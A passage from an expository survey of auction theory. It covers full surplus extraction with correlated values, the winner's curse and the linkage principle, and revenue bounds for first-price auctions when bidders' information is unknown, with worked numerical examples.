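Brooks and Du defend the independent-private-value assumption even though they doubt it is realistic. They argue that a model of information is useful if it leads to auctions that people can play (*simplicity*) and that still work in other circumstances (*portability*).

In the independent private value model, each bidder knows something only about their own value, and the values put bidders in a natural order. In the seller's best auction, higher bids bring a better chance of winning and higher payments. The lesson that a seller must deter bidders from slightly understating their values applies far beyond the model. By contrast, the best auction in a particular correlated model uses wagers tailored to the exact probabilities that the bidders assign to one another's values. The wagers may fail if the probabilities are slightly different, and a seller who runs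 an auction for years under changing conditions is unlikely to know those probabilities.

A model could instead include every possible correlation and use the auction to find out which one is real. Brooks and Du argue that the best auction for such a model would have to offer a separate set of lotteries for each pattern of beliefs. They doubt that people could find the intended equilibrium, and if people couldn't, the theory would no longer predict what bidders do.

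They also suggest that Myerson's third program was instructive because it was the hardest for the seller. When bidders have elaborate information about each other, the seller can often exploit it, so a model that leaves the seller little to exploit tends to have simple information. They therefore look for the information structure with the lowest *potential*, the most a seller could earn by choosing the best auction for it. For problems without an agreed benchmark, such as selling several products or financing a public good, they hope this search will provide one.

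Brooks and Du admit that the theory of worst-case information "has thus far failed to provide a foundation" for assuming independent private values. In the auction problems they survey, the information structures with the lowest potential always have independent signals, which supports the independence half of the assumption. But the bidders in these structures need not know their own values. In the common-value case, for example, the item's worth depends on the average of everyone's signals, as it does in the wallet game.

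One could respond by considering only information structures in which each bidder knows at least their own value. Bergemann and Morris's definition of BCE already allows for this minimum level of information, but Brooks and Du report that the corresponding theory of the best auction is at an early stage. Their case for simplicity is also incomplete, because they have no general definition of simplicity and treat the orderly structure of the independent model as sufficient. They concede that this structure makes a model easier for an economist to solve but doesn't guarantee that bidders will find the auction easy to play.

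## What changes when values are correlated and the seller knows how?

Myerson's closing example shows how the side bets from the previous section work. It uses the same two values as that section's independent case, 10 and 100, but Ada's and Ben's values now tend to match.

| | Ben's value is 10 | Ben's value is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's value is 10 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Ada's value is 100 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

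Each bidder is still equally likely to have either value, but now believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other bidder has the same value.

The seller asks both bidders for their values and applies these rules:

- If both report 100, a coin toss decides who buys the item for 100.
- If one reports 100 and the other 10, the high bidder buys the item for 100. The low bidder pays 30 and gets nothing.
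- If both report 10, a coin toss decides who receives 15 in cash. The other receives 5 in cash and the item.

Suppose Ben reports his value honestly and Ada's value is 10. If she reports 10, she loses 30 with probability 1/3. With probability 2/3 she gains 15, either all in cash or as 5 in cash and an item worth 10 to her. Her expected gain is zero, so she is willing to take part. Reporting 100 would be worse, because she would sometimes pay 100 for an item worth 10 to her.

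If Ada's value is 100, she also gets zero by being honest, since she pays 100 whenever she wins. If she claims 10, she loses 30 with probability 2/3. With probability 1/3 she gets either 15 in cash or 5 in cash plus an item worth 100, for an average of 60. Her expected gain from lying is −20 + 20 = 0, so she has no reason to lie.

The seller collects 100 when both values are high and 130 when they differ, and pays out 20 when both are low. Each case has probability 1/3, so she earns 70 on average. The higher value also averages 70 (100 with probability 2/3 and 10 with probability 1/3), so the bidders keep nothing on average. Economists call this *full surplus extraction*.

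In the independent case, the seller could earn at most 75 out of 77.5, losing 2.5 to the bidders' private information. She earns more than with correlated values only because a bidder with a value of 100 is more likely to turn up. With correlated values, her side bets let her avoid that kind of loss. Myerson calculated that if she could not pay bidders, she would do best to refuse any price below 100, and she would earn 66⅔.

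### The same auction with independent bidders

If the seller uses these rules when the values are independent, a low bidder meets a high rival half the time and expects a payoff of (15 − 30)/2 = −7.5, so she stays away. A high bidder who claims a value of 10 expects (60 − 30)/2 = 15, so she lies.

The bidders may do even better. If Ben always claims 10, whatever his value, Ada gains at least 15 by claiming 10 too, so both claiming 10 is an equilibrium. The seller then pays out 20 and gives the item away every time, even if she is right about the correlation. Myerson noticed this and offered a variant with the same average revenue. Two high bidders each pay 100, though only one gets the item. A high bidder facing a low one gets the item free, and the low one pays 40. Two low bidders receive 15 each, and one of them also gets the item. If Ben always claimed 10 under these rules, Ada would report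 a value of 100 honestly, because she would get the item free.

### The general condition

Cremer and McLean (1985), in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, gave sufficient conditions for full extraction when a buyer's value may also depend on the other buyers' characteristics. Three years later, Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when a seller of a single item can earn as much as if she knew every bidder's value. For bidders who maximise their average gain given their beliefs, the condition concerns those beliefs alone. Let p_m be the list of probabilities that a bidder of type m assigns to the other bidders' possible types. The condition requires that for no type m is there a set of weights w_k, each at least zero and adding up to 1, such that

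p_m = Σ w_k p_k, summed over all types k other than m.

The condition is that no type's belief is a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. With two types, this means that their beliefs differ. Myerson's bidders satisfy the condition because their two types assign probabilities (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) to the rival's values of 10 and 100. Independent bidders never satisfy it, because all of a bidder's types have the same belief.

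McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, explain the construction with a second-price auction that charges entry fees. In Myerson's example, a low bidder gains nothing in a second-price auction. A high bidder gains 90 when the other bids 10, so she expects 30. Before the auction, the seller makes each bidder choose one of two fees:

- a flat fee of 30, or
- a bet on the other's bid, in which the bidder pays 60 if the other bids 100 and receives 30 if the other bids 10.

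The bet is worth (2/3) × 30 − (1/3) × 60 = 0 to a low bidder, so she chooses it over paying the flat fee of 30. A high bidder would lose (2/3) × 60 − (1/3) × 30 = 30 on average by taking the bet, the same as the flat fee. Either choice takes all of her expected gain from the auction. Neither the bet nor the fee depends on a bidder's own bid, so bidding her value is still best. The seller earns an average of 40 from the auction and 30 from the bets and fees, 70 in all.

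The same method works for any number of types, as long as no type's belief is an average of the others'. A geometric argument then shows that each type has a bet that on average costs it nothing and costs every other type something. The seller raises the stakes until no other type would choose that bet.

Suppose a third type of bidder considers the rival's two values equally likely, so her belief is the average of the beliefs of Myerson's two types. If a bet is fair to her, its expected payoffs to the other two types must sum to zero. The seller therefore can't design a bet that she would accept and both others would refuse.

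McAfee and Reny extended the result to bidders whose values can lie anywhere in an interval. They proved that the seller can use a finite menu of fees to collect all but an arbitrarily small part of the bidders' gains, whatever those gains are, if and only if the analogous condition holds. It holds, for example, when every type considers some rival value more likely than any other type does.

Strong dependence isn't enough by itself. In one of McAfee and Reny's examples, a bidder with value t believes that her rival's value s has density 1 + (2s − 1)t on the interval from 0 to 1. A higher t makes a high s more likely, yet the bidder with t = 1/2 has a belief exactly halfway between those of t = 0 and t = 1. The expected cost of any bet on s is then a straight line in t. A bidder picks the cheapest fee on offer, and the lowest of several straight lines is a concave curve, one that never bends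 upwards. But her expected gain in a second-price auction is

t²/2 − t³/2 + t⁴/3,

which always bends upwards. If t is uniform, this gain averages 13/120. A concave fee averages at most its value at t = 1/2, and the fee there can't exceed the gain of 1/12, or she would stay away. So entry fees can collect at most 10/13 of her gain, or about 77%.

### What the result needs

Cremer and McLean noted that their condition holds in nearly all auctions with a fixed, finite number of types, which would make private information almost irrelevant to sellers. *Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts* (Arya, Demski and colleagues, 2009) quotes them calling this "counterfactual" and suggesting that the cost of gathering information may lead sellers to use simpler auctions.

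One problem is that the bets can become very large. Suppose the two bidders' values match with probability p, which is 2/3 in Myerson's example. Arya and colleagues give payments that extract the full surplus for any known p above 1/2, but those payments grow without limit as p approaches 1/2. The stakes for a low bidder in Myerson's version of the auction are as follows.

| Probability that the values match | Low bidder's loss if the other is high | Low bidder's gain if the other is low | Seller's extra revenue from using bets |
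|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 30 | 15 | 3.33 |
| 0.60 | 54 | 36 | 3.00 |
| 0.55 | 111 | 91 | 2.75 |
| 0.51 | 562 | 540 | 2.55 |

The last column compares the auction with refusing any price below 100. In the bottom row, bidders who value the item at 10 must risk 562 for the seller to earn 2.55 more.

Real bidders may be unable or unwilling to accept such terms. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, cites a proof by Jacques Robert that full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability, meaning a cap on what they can lose. In Myerson's example, the seller's revenue falls gradually as the cap tightens. If she can charge a losing bidder at most 15 instead of 30, she must sell only half the time when both bidders have low values for the bet to deter lying, and she earns 68⅓. If she can charge losers nothing, she goes back to refusing prices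 below 100 and earns 66⅔.

Risk aversion has a similar effect. Suppose a bidder minds losing 1 as much as she enjoys gaining 1.1. A low bidder would then reject the original bet, but the seller can cut the charge from 30 to about 27. The lower charge still deters high bidders, who also dislike losses more, and the seller earns 69.1. If losses weigh 1.5 times as much as gains, the necessary discount uses up all the extra revenue. Myerson expected only that the best auctions for risk-averse bidders might be somewhat less extreme.

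Mistakes about beliefs do more damage. Suppose the seller's estimate of the probability that the rival is high may be off by up to two percentage points in either direction, for either type of bidder. To ensure that low bidders take part and high bidders don't lie, she has to charge about 35 and pay about 19. If her estimate is right, low bidders make a profit and she earns 68.9. With a margin of five points, she would earn 66.3, less than she would earn without any bets.

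Arya and colleagues study a seller who must choose one set of rules before she knows p and who has to sell the item. She considers every p within some distance of an average value equally likely. If the average is 2/3, the best rules depend on that distance:

- Up to 1/12, she uses the side bets designed for the lowest possible p. Low bidders profit whenever the true p is higher.
- Between 1/12 and 1/6, she uses the range of possible correlations more cautiously, with rules under which honesty is best whatever the other bidder reports.
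- Beyond 1/6, the range includes independence and negative correlation. She ignores the correlation and runs a modified second-price auction.

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, replace each type's single belief with a set of beliefs and require honesty to be best for every belief in the set. If each type's set is far enough from those of the other types, a version of Cremer and McLean's condition still holds and the seller can still extract nearly everything. In the example above, the two types' beliefs start 1/3 apart, so small errors leave them distinct. When values form a continuum, neighbouring types may have almost the same belief, and even tiny errors can make their sets overlap. Lopomo and colleagues prove that with enough overlap, and if higher types never win less often than lower ones, the only auctions that meet the requirement are those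 in which honesty is best whatever the others report, such as second-price auctions.

A seller who runs thousands of similar auctions could try to learn the probabilities from past bids. Albert and colleagues analyse a single bidder whose value is correlated with something the seller can observe, as when a bid on the search term "shoes" might predict a value for "Nike". They design rules that remain incentive-compatible with high probability when the seller has only estimated the distribution. The seller can collect nearly all the surplus after a manageable number of observations if there is enough correlation, but no finite number of observations can guarantee this if there is too little.

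Full extraction also requires a bidder's belief to reveal her value. Suppose that on some days the values are independent, and only the bidders know which days. On such a day, bidders with values of 10 and 100 have the same belief about the rival, so no bet can separate them and the seller can't collect everything. Cremer and McLean's result holds for nearly every prior over a fixed number of types. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, instead consider families of priors that include all mixtures of their members. If even one prior in such a family has beliefs that don't determine preferences, full extraction is impossible for nearly every prior in it. Which result is relevant depends on whether the types are a fixed list or bidders may have other kinds of information, and neither paper settles that.

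### Affiliated values and ordinary auctions

Correlation matters even if the seller never offers a bet, because it changes how the familiar auctions compare. Milgrom and Weber analysed bidders whose information is *affiliated*. Roughly, a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely. For two bidders with joint density f, and any pair of signals for each, the exact condition is

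f(high, high) × f(low, low) ≥ f(high, low) × f(low, high).

Myerson's example satisfies the affiliation inequality, since 1/9 is more than 1/36. Independent signals satisfy it with equality. Milgrom and Weber's ranking of auctions assumes that bidders are risk-neutral and differ only in their signals.

Revenue equivalence can fail when private values are correlated. Let Ada's and Ben's values x and y have the joint density 1 + (2x − 1)(2y − 1) for x and y between 0 and 1. Each value is still uniform, as in the basic example, but the two are now affiliated. The second-price auction's expected revenue is the average of the lower value, which is 11/30, or about 0.367. The first-price auction earns about 0.334 in equilibrium. With independent values, both earn 0.333.

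This is because underbidding is less tempting in the second-price auction. Suppose Ada values the item at 0.8 and considers bidding like someone who values it at 0.6. In the first-price auction, she would pay 0.296 if she won, the same as a bidder whose value is 0.6. In the second-price auction, she would pay Ben's bid, and her own high value makes a high bid from Ben more likely. She would expect to pay 0.347 if she won, whereas a bidder whose value is 0.6 would expect to pay 0.313. Bidding low therefore saves her less than in the first-price auction, and the seller can leave her a smaller gain.

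Economists call the general idea the *linkage principle*. The seller earns more on average when the price is more closely linked to information that is affiliated with the winner's own. The side bets use the same fact, but they require the seller to know the probabilities exactly. A second-price auction creates the link automatically because the winner pays the rival's bid.

### The winner's curse

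When an item has a common value, winning can be bad news about its worth, as in the earlier oil example. Consider three oil companies bidding for a tract. They know beforehand only that its value could lie anywhere in a very wide range. Each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within 12 million of the true value, and the errors are independent. If the tract is worth 100 million, the three estimates average 94, 100 and 106 million from lowest to highest. Each company's estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is on average 6 million too high. If every company bid its estimate in a first-price auction, the winner would lose 6 million on average. With eleven companies, the average loss would be 10 million.

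Milgrom and Weber report that petroleum engineers blamed the winner's curse for the oil industry's low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Wilson showed that rational bidders allow for the curse by bidding below their estimates. The size of the reduction depends on the auction.

In the first-price auction, each company bids 12 million less than its estimate in equilibrium. In the second-price auction, a company with estimate x bids the tract's expected value assuming that its strongest rival's estimate is also x, because that is when a small change in its bid matters. The third estimate would then be lower, which suggests that the tract is worth less than x, and the expected value is x − 4 million.

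In the ascending auction, or *English auction*, companies also learn from each other as the price rises. The company with the lowest estimate leaves when the price reaches that estimate. The other two see it leave and can infer its estimate. The next company leaves when the price reaches the midpoint between its own estimate and the first company's. The results for estimates of 94, 100 and 106 are as follows.

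| Auction | What the companies do | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | Bid 82, 88 and 94 | 94 |
| Second-price | Bid 90, 96 and 102 | 96 |
| English | Leave at 94 and 97, and the last one wins | 97 |

The same figures are the average prices over all possible estimates when the tract is worth 100. Milgrom and Weber proved in general that the English auction earns at least as much on average as the second-price auction, which earns at least as much as the first-price auction. The price depends only on the winner's estimate in the first-price auction, on the second-highest estimate in the second-price auction, and on both losing estimates in the English auction. The English auction's advantage over the second-price auction disappears with private values, since a bidder who knows her own value learns nothing useful from seeing others leave. It also disappears with only two bidders, because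 the auction ends as soon as one leaves.

For the same reason, the seller gains by committing to publish expert appraisals, whether they are favourable or not. If she could prove that the tract was worth exactly 100, competition would raise the price to 100. More generally, bidders profit from information that nobody else has, even if it isn't very accurate. In Milgrom and Weber's example of a first-price auction, two bidders who share the same good estimate earn nothing, while a third with a worse but independent estimate may make a profit.

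Milgrom and Weber thought their ranking might explain why, by one estimate, at least 75% of the world's auctions use ascending bids. Other considerations can reverse the ranking. With independent private values and risk-averse bidders, the seller prefers the first-price auction. Motty Perry and Philip Reny argued in 1999 that the linkage principle can fail when several units are for sale.

Even the English auction leaves the winner 3 million in the oil example, and a seller who was sure of the model could take nearly all of it. Two honest estimates can never differ by more than 24 million, so she could ask the companies for their estimates and heavily fine any company that reported over 24 million less than a rival. Honest companies would never pay the fine, but a company that understated its estimate by 1 million would be fined with a probability of at most 1 in 576, and one that understated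 it by 100,000 with a probability of at most 1 in 57,600. The fines needed to deter ever smaller lies would grow without limit.

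## What can happen in a first-price auction when signals may be correlated in any way?

Milgrom and Weber could rank the familiar auctions because they assumed that the bidders' signals are affiliated. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017) drop this assumption in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*. They fix only the distribution of values and find the lowest bids that any information structure can produce. By the equivalence theorem, these are the lowest bids in any Bayes correlated equilibrium of the auction.

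### One auction, three levels of revenue

Suppose an item is worth the same amount v to Ada and Ben, and v is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. There is no reserve price. Whoever wins, the bidders and the seller together gain 1/2 on average, so the bidders' information affects only how the three of them divide this amount.

If Ada and Ben have the same information, the seller's expected revenue is 1/2, the item's full expected value. Both bid 1/2 if they know only the prior, and both bid v if they know v. In either case, if one of them bid less, the other could outbid them and still profit.

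Now suppose that Ada knows v and Ben knows only the prior. Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber studied this kind of auction in 1983. In equilibrium, Ada bids v/2 and Ben picks a bid at random between 0 and 1/2. If Ben bids b, he wins when v is below 2b, and the item is then worth b on average, so he breaks even with every bid in this range and is willing to randomise. If Ada bids b, she wins with probability 2b, so her average gain is 2b(v − b). This is the same expression as in the example with independent private values, and it is highest at b = v/2. Ada gains 1/6 on average, Ben gains nothing and the seller collects 1/3.

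Revenue can fall further, because Ada strictly prefers her bid to any higher one. For instance, if v is 0.6, she gains 0.18 by bidding 0.3 and would gain only 0.16 by bidding 0.4. Ben's bids could be slightly lower and she would still not want to raise hers. To find the lowest possible revenue, we should look for information that leaves bidders only just unwilling to bid more.

### The information that is worst for the seller

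Suppose Ada and Ben each see a private signal between 0 and 1. The signals are independent, and each is below s with probability √s. The item is worth the higher of the two signals to both bidders. Both signals are below s with probability √s × √s = s, so the value is still uniform, as the prior requires. For example, Ada and Ben could be art dealers who have each found one potential customer for a painting. Whichever dealer wins the painting will eventually sell it to the customer who offers more.

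In equilibrium, each bidder bids s/3. This is the average of the other's signal, given that it is below s:

(1/√s) ∫₀ˢ x/(2√x) dx = s/3.

The higher signal equals v, so the winner pays v/3. The seller collects 1/6 on average and each bidder gains 1/6.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose Ada's signal is 1/4, so she should bid 1/12. The table shows what happens if Ben follows the rule and she bids something else.

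| Ada's bid | Her chance of winning | Average worth of the item when she wins | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.057 |
| 0.083 (equilibrium) | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 0.188 | 3/4 | 0.299 | 0.083 |
| 0.333 | 1 | 0.417 | 0.083 |

Lower bids make her worse off, and higher bids leave her exactly as well off as before. For a general signal s, bidding like someone with a higher signal s′ gives her

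√s (s − s′/3) + ∫ₛˢ′ (x − s′/3)/(2√x) dx = (2/3) s√s,

and s′ has dropped out. By raising her bid, she wins some auctions in which Ben's signal, and therefore the item's value, is higher than her own signal. Her profit on these exactly offsets the higher price she pays in the auctions she would have won anyway. If she instead bids like someone with a lower signal, she wins only when her own signal is the higher one and therefore equals the item's value. She then faces the same choice as a bidder with independent private values, for whom s/3 is the best bid.

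The winner's curse is severe here. A bidder with a signal of 0 expects the item to be worth 1/3, the average of the other bidder's signal, but bids 0 because her equilibrium bid could win only if the other signal were 0 too and the item worth nothing. Every bidder expects the item to be worth at least 1/3, so a seller who offered it at that price would always sell it and earn twice as much as from the auction. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer noticed a similar weakness in auctions with this kind of information in 2002.

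### Why revenue can't fall below 1/6

If both bidders always bid 0, either could win every time by bidding a penny. More generally, if the winning bid is low too often, a bidder gains by raising her low bids. Bergemann and colleagues show that it is enough to consider one kind of change, a *uniform upward deviation* to b, in which the bidder replaces every bid below b with b and leaves her other bids unchanged.

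Suppose first that the equilibrium treats the bidders alike and that the winning bid is an increasing function β(v) of the item's value. Let Ada deviate to β(w) for some value w. If v is above w, the winning bid was already higher than β(w), so nothing changes. If v is below w, she now wins for certain and pays β(w). In half of these auctions she would have won anyway, and she now pays β(w) instead of β(v). In the other half she would have lost, and she now gains v − β(w). The deviation doesn't pay if her losses are at least as large as her gains:

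½ ∫₀ʷ [β(w) − β(v)] dv ≥ ½ ∫₀ʷ [v − β(w)] dv.

Collecting the terms in β(w) gives

β(w) ≥ (1/2w) ∫₀ʷ [v + β(v)] dv.

(The short introduction that Bergemann, Brooks and Morris published in 2018 under the same title misprints the limits of integration. The limits here match the slides that Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2016) presented, also titled *First price auctions with general information structures*.)

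The function β(v) = v/3 satisfies this condition with equality, since the integral of 4v/3 from 0 to w is 2w²/3. No other solution is lower at any point. To see why, suppose some solution fell below v/3, and let M be its largest shortfall. Then β(v) is at least v/3 − M everywhere, so the right-hand side is at least w/3 − M/2. The condition then limits the shortfall to M/2, which contradicts the definition of M.

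The argument also works without the assumptions about β. The condition requires that, among auctions in which the winning bid is below b, the average value plus the average winning bid is at most 2b. It still applies if the winning bid is random for each value. Pairing the lowest winning bids with the lowest values, while keeping the frequency of each winning bid the same, lowers the average value in auctions with low winning bids, so the condition still holds. The rearranged winning bids must therefore be at least v/3 for each v, and the same limit applies to the original frequencies because rearranging didn't change them. If the equilibrium treats the bidders differently, adding their two conditions gives the same result.

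So in every equilibrium, under every information structure, the probability that the winning bid is below b is at most 3b. For example, the seller receives less than 0.1 at most 30% of the time. This is a *first-order stochastic dominance* result, which is stronger than a lower bound on average revenue.

### More bidders and correlated values

The general theorem allows any number of bidders and any correlation between their values, as long as the prior is symmetric, meaning that swapping the bidders' names leaves it unchanged. The bound depends only on m, the average of all the values except the highest.

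A bidder who raises her bid wins some auctions she would otherwise have lost. If the highest-value bidder normally wins, and a loser knows nothing about which of the other values is hers, she expects the item to be worth m, the average of those values. Any other allocation would raise the losers' average value and give them more reason to raise their bids. The equilibrium with the lowest revenue is therefore efficient, and it gives the bidders the largest possible total gain.

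An example from the slides shows how vague information about the losing values can reduce the price. Suppose three bidders value an item at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If everyone knows all the values, the price is 0.6. If everyone knows who has the highest value and what the other two values are, but not which loser has which value, each loser expects the item to be worth 0.45 to them, and the price falls to 0.45.

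Let Q be the distribution function of m, and let N be the number of bidders. In the worst case for the seller, the bidders' signals are independent, each with distribution function Q^(1/N). The highest signal equals m and goes to the bidder with the highest value. The winning bid is then

β(m) = (1/K(m)) ∫ x dK(x), with K = Q^((N−1)/N),

where the integral runs over values of x up to m. This is the average of the highest rival signal, given that it is below m. The theorem states that in any equilibrium under any information structure, the winning bid is at least as high, in the sense of stochastic dominance, as in this one.

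With a common value that is uniform on 0 to 1, m equals v and the formula gives a winning bid of v(N − 1)/(2N − 1). The lowest possible revenue is 1/6 with two bidders, 1/5 with three and about 0.237 with ten. This minimum never exceeds 1/4, half the item's average value, for any number of bidders.

With two bidders, m is the lower value. Each bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 in every row of the next table, and the rows differ only in how the two values are related.

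| Relationship between the values | Revenue if both bidders see both values | Lowest possible revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 1/2 | 0.167 |
| Independent | 1/3 | 0.096 |
| Always add up to 1 | 1/4 | 0.083 |

Negative correlation lowers the seller's floor because it makes the lower value smaller on average.

If the prior isn't symmetric, the seller can average it over all permutations of the bidders and apply the theorem to the averaged prior. This gives a valid lower limit on revenue, but there may be no equilibrium that reaches it. The information that produces the extremes is also very specific. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in a draft titled *Information in the first price auction*, remark that it seems unlikely to arise in practice.

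### Independent values that the bidders may not know

In the example with independent uniform values, the seller collects 1/3 on average and the bidders share another 1/3 when each knows only their own value. These averages are the same if both bidders know both values, because the higher-value bidder then wins at a price equal to the lower value. The averages can differ when the bidders' information lies between these two cases.

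Consider first the *unknown-values* case, in which bidders may know as little as the prior. The lower of the two values is below m with probability 2m − m². Putting this into the general formula and averaging gives a minimum revenue of

5/3 − π/2 ≈ 0.096,

which is less than a third of the usual figure. (The 2015 draft reports 0.133 because it averages the winning bid as if the lower value were uniform.) The bidders' total gain rises from 1/3 to about 0.571.

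Such low bids can be an equilibrium because the extra auctions a bidder would win by bidding slightly more are worth much less to her than the ones she already wins. The draft calls this an "upward deviator's curse", and it is why the seller can't count on competition to push bids up. For example, if Ada's signal is 0.5, her bid under the formula is about 0.145. When she wins with that bid, Ben's value is 0.5 and hers lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. If she raises her bid slightly, she also wins when Ben's signal is slightly above 0.5, but in those auctions Ben has the higher value and hers is only slightly above 0.5.

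At the other extreme, the seller can collect almost 2/3 on average, which is the average of the higher value. The mediator draws a number x between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. She tells the higher-value bidder to bid the fraction x of the way from the lower value to the higher one, and the other bidder to bid slightly less. The bidders then know roughly what the higher value is but not whose it is. The loser therefore bids above his own value without knowing it, and the winner doesn't lower her bid because the other bid is probably just below it. If x averages 0.9, the seller collects an average of 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.633, and this amount approaches 2/3 as x gets closer to 1.

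Information can also cause the bidder with the lower value to win every time. Suppose that each bidder sees only the *other's* value and bids half of it. Ada knows nothing about her own value beyond the prior, and Ben bids half of her value. If she bids b, she wins when her value is below 2b, so the item is worth b to her on average when she wins. Every bid up to 1/2 gives her an average gain of zero, so she has no reason to change her bid from half of Ben's value, and the same is true of Ben. Since each bid is half of the rival's value, the bidder with the lower value always bids more.

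The short introduction describes the bidders as bidding their whole signal, but that would not be an equilibrium. If Ben bid Ada's full value, Ada would win with a bid of b only when her value was below b, so she would pay b for something worth b/2 on average.

With the correct bids, the item goes to the bidder who values it less, and the total gain is 1/3, the smallest possible when the item always sells. The seller receives all of it, so the bidders gain nothing, even though the average price and the distribution of each pair of bids are the same as with independent private values. The auction achieves half of the best possible total. The computer scientists Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos proved that first-price auctions with independent private values achieve at least 1 − 1/e of it, or about 63%. The example depends on independence. If Ada's value were always 1 and Ben's always 0, no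 equilibrium could give the item to Ben and leave both bidders with nothing.

### When bidders know at least their own values

In the *known-values* case, each bidder knows their own value and may have any further information about the other's. This assumes private values but doesn't restrict beliefs, so it is weaker than assuming independent private values. Since the bidders know more, fewer outcomes are possible than in the unknown-values case.

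Ada can guarantee herself a profit because she knows her own value. Bergemann and colleagues assume that nobody bids more than the item could be worth to them, which rules out equilibria where Ben drives up the price with a bid he knows will lose. If Ada's value is v and she bids v/2, she wins whenever Ben's value is below v/2. This happens with probability v/2 and earns her v/2, so her expected profit is at least v²/4, which averages 1/12 over her possible values. No other bid guarantees her more. The two bidders therefore gain at least 1/6 between them, and the seller can collect at most 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2.

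It takes little to move towards this limit. Suppose that the higher-value bidder learns the other's value if it is more than half of her own, and otherwise learns only that it is less. When she learns his value, she bids it, and he chooses his losing bids so that she has no reason to bid less. Otherwise, he bids his own value, which could lie anywhere up to half of hers. She then bids half her value, which wins for certain, and any lower bid would reduce her average gain. The seller collects 5/12 on average, instead of 1/3 when both bidders know both values, because a winner who doesn't know the exact losing value bids more than she needs to.

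To reach 1/2, the mediator must hide the losing value more carefully. Suppose that Ada's value is 1 and the mediator tells her to bid 0.8. She knows that Ben's value is exactly 0.8 with probability 0.36 and is otherwise equally likely to be anywhere below that. Ben, who knows that he will lose, bids his value. If Ada obeys, she wins and gains 0.2. If she bids 0.5 instead, she gains 0.5 with probability 0.4, which is also 0.2 on average. No other bid does better. The mediator can arrange every recommendation so that Ada is indifferent in this way, so the extra information is worth nothing to her. With a value of 1, she gains 1/4 on average and pays 0.75, although Ben's value averages only 0.5. The construction resembles the grouping of buyers in the earlier pricing result, where information changed the seller's prices without raising her profit. It works for any number of bidders and for any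 prior, symmetric or not.

The lowest revenue is much harder to find when bidders know their values. Ada no longer learns anything about her own value from losing, so the mediator can only influence her beliefs about Ben. Her incentive to raise her bid also depends on her value, so there is a separate condition for each possible value, and it isn't clear which bidders should win with which bids. The 2016 slides list the general problem as open.

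Bergemann and colleagues did solve it for two possible values. Suppose that each bidder values the item at 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. With independent private values, the seller collects 1/4. The mediator can reduce this by telling each bidder who values the item to bid "low" or "high":

- If only one bidder values it, that bidder hears "low".
- If both do, then with probability 0.83 one of them, chosen by a coin toss, hears "high" and the other hears "low". With probability 0.17, both hear "high".

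A bidder who hears "low" bids a token amount, and a bidder who hears "high" draws a bid between 0 and 0.293 from a fixed distribution. After either message, the bidder believes that the rival will bid practically nothing with probability 0.707 and will otherwise draw a bid from the distribution used after "high". A token bid gains 0.707 on average, and so does a bid of 0.293, which always wins. The distribution gives every bid in between the same average gain, so neither bidder can gain by departing from these instructions.

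A bidder who values the item gains 0.707, compared with 0.5 under independent private values. The seller's average revenue is 0.75 − 0.707, or about 0.043. A bidder who hears "low" probably faces a rival who doesn't want the item, and a bidder who hears "high" probably faces a rival who heard "low". Small bids are reasonable after each message because they are also reasonable after the other.

The next table compares the ranges for both examples. In the unknown-values rows, the seller can come as close as she likes to the highest revenue.

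| Values, and the least that bidders know | Lowest revenue | Revenue with independent private values | Highest revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, only the prior | 0.096 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Uniform, their own value | Not known exactly | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 1, only the prior | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 or 1, their own value | 0.043 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the usual assumption gives the highest possible revenue. A bidder with a value of 1 can always beat a rival with a value of 0 by bidding almost nothing, which guarantees her the 0.5 that she earns with independent private values. Additional information can therefore only help the bidders at the seller's expense.

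For uniform values, the draft estimates the missing figure by linear programming. With ten possible values and 50 possible bids, the program has 250,000 unknown probabilities. The lowest revenue is about 0.11 with known values and 0.06 with unknown values. The second figure is well below the exact 0.096, so the coarse grid probably makes the first too low as well. But the calculation suggests that most of the fall from 0.333 can happen when bidders know their own values perfectly. In the same calculations, serious misallocation occurs only when bidders don't know their own values.

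The width of these ranges depends heavily on the prior. If each bidder values the item at 1 with probability 0.1 and at 0 otherwise, the lowest revenue with known values is 2.6% of the revenue with independent private values. If each value is instead below v with probability v^0.1, so that most values are close to 0, the highest revenue is 3.1 times the revenue with independent private values. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the first ratio can be arbitrarily small and the second arbitrarily large. They also note that adding a large constant to every value would bring both ratios close to 1, because competition would make the price include the part of the value that everyone is sure of.

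A seller limited to a first-price auction can narrow the range of possible revenue with a reserve price. Suppose that two bidders know their own uniform values and the reserve is r. The item sells whenever either value is above r, because otherwise that bidder could win it for barely more than r. The probability of a sale is therefore 1 − r², and the seller earns at least r(1 − r²) whatever else the bidders know. At r = 0.577, this is about 0.385, more than the seller would earn without a reserve under independent private values. The draft's calculations on a coarse grid give a similar guarantee of 0.37 for the best reserve price, but only 0.24 for the best entry fee. Under independent private values, the reserve price and the entry fee would be equally effective.

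## Which auction guarantees the most when the seller does not know the bidders' information?

When two bidders compete for an item with a uniform common value, a first-price auction brings the seller at least 1/6 on average, whatever the bidders know. To find out whether another auction can guarantee more, economists compare the lowest average revenue that each auction could bring.

### Guarantee and potential

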